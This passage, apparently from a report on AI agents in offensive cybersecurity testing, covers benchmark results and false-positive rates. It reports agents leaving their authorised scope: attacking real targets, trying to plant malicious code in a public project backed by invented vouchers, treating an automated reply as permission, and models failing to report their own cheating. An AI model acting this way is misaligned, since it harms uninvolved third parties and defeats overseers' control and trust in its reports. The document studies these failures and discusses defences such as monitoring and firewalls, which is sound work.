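Results have since improved sharply. In December 2026, AISI published results for Zero Energy, a better-defended simulated network with no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

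| Model | Simulated network | Runs finished | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run time and cost were 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. These runs are the strongest evidence so far that an agent can work on a difficult technical task for a day or more and finish it repeatedly.

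Twelve successes on one network show that the model is consistent on that network, but they are weak evidence about others, much as three successes on one ShellBench task are weak evidence about the other 99. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first, and some standard protections were off. Nobody was defending the network, so the result doesn't show that either model could get past a competent security team, as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

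GPT-6 Astra did less well on a wider range of targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a benchmark of challenges built on real software. The model left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none in the top tier, though it did discover new vulnerabilities in widely used products during the testing.

### Where experts are still needed

Some security tasks no longer need an expert. The research organisation RAND had previously given people capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Participants almost never solved the harder ones, even with eight hours and chatbots from August 2025. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Claude Code solved each in under an hour,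 for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no real security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck.

The retest used a different model, replaced the chatbot with an agent and removed the human participant as intermediary, so it can't show how much each change contributed. In at least one case, a model also saved time by building on another model's earlier work on the target. But the rise from almost no successes to a full set is far too large for this to explain.

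In a capture-the-flag challenge, the agent has succeeded and can stop once it finds the hidden text, which it won't find if the weakness it suspects is imaginary. A penetration test has no such check, so the agent has to judge whether a suspected weakness is real, whether it matters and whether enough of the network remains unexamined to justify carrying on.

Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reports that early users of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 still needed experienced people for those judgments. The security company Palo Alto Networks found 75 bugs with these and similar models, compared with its usual 5 to 10 a month, but reported a false-positive rate of about 30%. If the 75 were all real and made up 70% of what the models flagged, the company's staff also had to dismiss about 32 false alarms. That would be worthwhile only for a company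 with experts who can tell real bugs from false alarms.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used software project Curl, got less impressive results, with one minor bug and several false positives. This may be because Curl's code had fewer bugs left to find. The testing company XBOW rated Mythos Preview highly for reading source code but lower for confirming that a weakness could be exploited.

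These accounts have the same limits as the Fugu quotations, and several come from companies that sell expertise or tools for directing such models. They also predate GPT-6 Astra. But the false positives they describe agree with what Lin and colleagues measured. The networking company Cisco reported better results when it told models to make each claim checkable and then check it than when it told them to be careful.

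### Actions outside the scope

Besides wasting people's time with false findings, an agent can act outside the scope of a test and harm someone who never agreed to it. In July 2026 AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems and traced it to an evaluation in which agents were attacking simulated networks. AISI had given the agents access to the live internet so that they could download tools, and had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

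According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. The project's maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

The ten runs were 8% of the 122, but rates for the seven models ranged from zero to 21%. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten, out of 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol for one, out of 35. The other five models had none in 44 runs between them. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. A single decision may therefore have led to several of the ten.

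The instructions were part of the problem because they listed the networks in scope and several systems outside it, but didn't specify what agents could use the internet for (OpenAI, 2026). In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its scope. AISI doesn't think these flaws fully explain the behaviour, because agents also left their scope in runs where they had everything they needed.

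In September AISI tested whether similar behaviour would occur in a simulation. GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on outside software, but GPT-5.6 Sol did in 6.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). These figures count only completed attacks, so the share of runs with some unsanctioned action may well be higher. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say only the listed local systems were in scope.

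GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, which the other two models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A client would want an agent to ask for permission, but asking helps only if somebody answers and the agent waits.

### One model, four violation rates

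A single model's measured rate varies greatly from test to test. The table shows four results for GPT-5.6 Sol, each measured with some or all of its usual safeguards off or in a specially designed test.

| Test | What counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | Another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's runs with live internet | Unsanctioned action against real targets | 3% | Mythos 5: 21% |
| AISI's simulation | Completed attack on outside software | 6.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 29.2% |
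| AISI's wider security tests | Attempt to cheat, including by leaving scope | 12.6% | Mythos Preview: 7.8% |
| OpenAI's difficult or impossible tasks | Going beyond the authorised target | 48% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

The third row comes from Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) and the fourth from OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra. The second and fourth rows rank the same two models in opposite orders. The security company Socket complained in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the launch post left out the independent findings, although OpenAI included them in the longer system card.

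These figures don't show how often an agent would leave its scope in paid work. Working safeguards would probably stop some violations, and clearer instructions would prevent others. A model may also behave differently if it detects signs of a simulation. AISI considers this the main limitation of its September test. The measured rate could be too low if the model acts more cautiously in response, or too high if it acts as if its actions have no real consequences.

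The mix of tasks may have the largest effect on how often an agent leaves its scope. For example, an agent might leave its scope in 29% of tasks with no easy solution and in 0.1% of all others. Its overall rate would be about 1.5% if one task in 20 had no easy solution and about 15% if half did. In a simulation OpenAI ran using more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

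Security assessments probably contain more hard tasks than most work does. A tester may find no way into a well-protected network within the scope and time allowed, and should then report that. An agent that treats this result as failure has a reason to look outside the scope. Testers also need a model that will carry out attacks. Claude Code refused the task in Lin and colleagues' study, so security firms may well ask for versions with looser safeguards. Their conditions would then be closer to AISI's than an ordinary user's are.

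### How many clean runs are enough

Lin and colleagues saw no agent leave its scope, and a Fugu tester reported the same of one assessment. To see what a clean record is worth, let v be the chance of a violation in each run. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − v)^n. The highest rate that is still compatible with them at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

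v = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean runs, with no violations | Highest compatible violation rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One clean run is compatible with a violation rate of up to 95%, because an agent with that rate would still complete one run in 20 without a violation. The run rules out almost nothing, though it doesn't make such a high rate likely, and any confidence has to come from other evidence, such as results for similar agents. By the same standard, the two clean ARTEMIS runs are compatible with a rate of up to 78%. A reported rate of 0%, like GPT-6 Astra's in OpenAI's test, should also come with the number of runs.

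If an agent completes n runs without a violation, the 95% upper bound on its violation rate is close to 3/n when n is large. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 runs if none contains a violation, or 473 if one does. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 300 runs would come to about $50,000. Even if the agent's true rate was 1%, a company that carried out 200 assessments a year would have an 87% chance of at least one violation in that year.

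The calculation assumes independent runs on networks like those the agent will face in practice. Three hundred runs on Zero Energy wouldn't meet this assumption, partly because AISI disabled internet access, which left the models little opportunity to attack anyone else.

It also assumes that somebody would notice a violation. In July, AISI discovered the unsanctioned activity through general network monitoring three days after it began. If monitoring catches only half of all violations, 300 apparently clean runs put the upper limit on the true rate at 2%, not 1%. An independent log of every connection would reveal the violations that monitoring misses. The agent's own account can't be relied on for this, because AISI found that models did not reliably report cheating when asked.

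An owner who can't do hundreds of test runs can still limit the harm a violation can cause. In Lin and colleagues' study, the monitors could stop the agent, shut down its machine or cut its network connection. AISI now plans to restrict internet access in its simulated networks and to watch runs as they happen. Such limits address harm separately from success, just as Princeton scores safety separately. A firewall that lets an agent reach only the agreed addresses works equally well whether the agent would have strayed in one run out of three or one in 3,000, but it can't stop the agent from damaging a system that is in scope.
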